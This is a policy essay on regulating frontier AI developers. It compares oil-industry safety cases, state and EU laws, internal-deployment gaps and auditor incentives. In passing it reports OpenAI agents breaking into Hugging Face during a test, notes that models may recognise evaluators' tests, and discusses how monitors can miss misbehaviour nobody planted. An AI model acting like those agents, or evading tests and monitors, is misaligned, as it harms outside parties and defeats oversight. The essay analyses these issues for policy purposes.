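Britain adopted safety cases for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. The United States did not require a comparable system until after the 2010 spill. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, even though many of the same companies operated in both places. The oil spill commission attributed the difference to culture and regulation, not to the work itself. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of safety cases, because the two places differed in other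 ways, but it is hard to attribute the gap to the companies' technology.

Oil engineers can calculate the pressure in a well, but a developer about to start a training run would have to predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, and then argue that nobody will lose control of it. This would be a more demanding form of internal constraint if only OpenAI's own managers had to accept the argument, but it would amount to a licence if a regulator could reject it.

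The accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and those meetings could grow into an industry standards body. The oil industry's experience with such a body is a warning. The American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the industry's safety standards and was also its main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. The government then adopted many of them as regulations. When the Deepwater Horizon's well blew out, no meaningful federal rule covered how to cement a well or test the cement.

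An AI standards body would be more credible if it did no lobbying and if people outside the companies had votes. One way to give its rules more force is to have a public agency approve them, as happens with FINRA. Without that approval, companies that disagree about a safeguard will find it easiest to settle on what they all already do.

### What the law adds

Several laws now give outsiders rights that the accord does not. The table compares the main ones.

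| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Models used internally | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Safety framework, with a detailed report once the model is on the market |
| Power to test a company's claims | None in the law | None in the law | The Commission may evaluate a model or appoint experts to do it |
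| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. For a company with $50 billion of annual revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. European officials can also demand documents and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, so in principle they have the powers over a model that the NRC has over a reactor.

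The two state laws are similar in most other ways, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares them section by section. New York requires large developers to register and to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Of the two, only California protects employees who report dangers. Both let a company revise its safety framework as long as it publishes the change within 30 days, so a developer can still amend a promise it would rather not keep.

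Whether a developer must report an incident also depends on how the law defines one. Under California's law, loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts if it undermines the developer's controls outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test and nobody was hurt, so it is not clear that this law required the company to report it. California sued over the incident on other grounds.

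Illinois has gone further on one point and will require audits from 2028, which would give outside checks a legal basis that does not depend on a developer's goodwill. How well an audit requirement works depends on its rules for who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and who reads the report. The accord leaves these questions open.

### Models that never leave the building

All these laws work best when a company sells a product, because customers and researchers can then examine it and officials can require the paperwork by the release date. But most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Kwon and Casper identify three reasons rules may not cover such models.

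It is often unclear whether a law applies to a model used inside the company that developed it. California and New York require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A model that begins as an experiment may be writing most of a team's code a few months later without anyone having decided to deploy it. In Europe, using a system for one's own purposes can count as putting it into service. Kwon and Casper think the law therefore covers most internal models, but its boundaries are untested.

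Internal models also change between reports. A company might assess a model in January, then give it new tools and train it further on the company's own code in February. The company decides which changes are material, and if it judges each one too small to count, it doesn't have to report anything until the next quarterly summary. OpenAI first saw an agent on a message board about seven weeks before the Hugging Face attack ended, so the whole sequence could have happened between two quarterly reports.

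The last reason is that officials cannot ask about a model they have not heard of. A bill in the US Congress would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights from developers. But its main penalty applies only when a company releases a system to others, so a developer could keep a powerful model in-house for years without the department having any reason to ask. New York's register will list developers but not the models they are running. Quarterly summaries reveal more, but officials receive only the company's description, without the test results behind it.

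Researchers try out thousands of model versions, so stricter rules that required a report on each one would overwhelm both researchers and officials. Regulators could avoid most of this by requiring reports only for models that are allowed to take actions such as starting training runs or changing production code, and not for those that only answer questions in a sealed test. Someone with access would still need to check that the test was sealed.

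### The limits of outside checks

An auditor who depends on a developer for work has a reason to be lenient. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an audit contract is worth $2 million a year and would normally run for five more years. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, it costs the auditor $3 million on average. If softening the report carries a 5 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost the auditor $20 million, it costs only $1 million on average. This difference can influence a close call even if the auditor isn't corrupt.

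The remedy is to change who picks and pays the auditor, and experimental evidence supports this. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Researchers worked with the regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. A public body could assign AI auditors in the same way, with developers paying into the fund.

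Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as payment. METR took no fee for its investigation of OpenAI, but it could investigate only because the company had invited it. A central fund would not solve this problem, so evaluators would also need a right of access that no single developer could withdraw.

Measurement is a harder problem. The auditors in Gujarat could put an instrument in a chimney, but AI evaluators have no agreed unit of danger, and a model may recognise their tests. Under the accord, auditors address the easier question of whether a company's controls are working as intended. They could, for example, plant 300 records of known misbehaviour among a monitor's inputs. If the monitor flagged every one, its true miss rate for such cases would very likely be below 1 per cent. That result would be useful, but it would not show whether the monitor catches kinds of misbehaviour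 that nobody thought to plant. A company could therefore pass an honest audit and still be unsafe, as Boeing's aircraft were even though they complied with the rules.

A favourable audit may even do harm. King and Lenox suggest that membership of Responsible Care worked partly as insurance, because a company could point to it after an accident as proof that it had not been negligent. In the earlier example, the developer delayed its launch only if it expected to bear more than 10 per cent of the cost of a disaster. If a clean audit made the developer harder to sue and so cut its expected share from 12 to 8 per cent, it would launch without the delay.

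Regulators may also know less than the people they regulate. The FAA relied on Boeing's engineers, and the Interior Department on the oil industry's standards, because neither agency could do all the work itself. AI companies can also pay experts far more than a government can. But the gap is not inevitable. Britain's AI Security Institute found dangerous behaviour in GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's own tests had not revealed, though the institute had no power to block the release. The FAA could block Boeing's planes, but it did not listen to its own experts.
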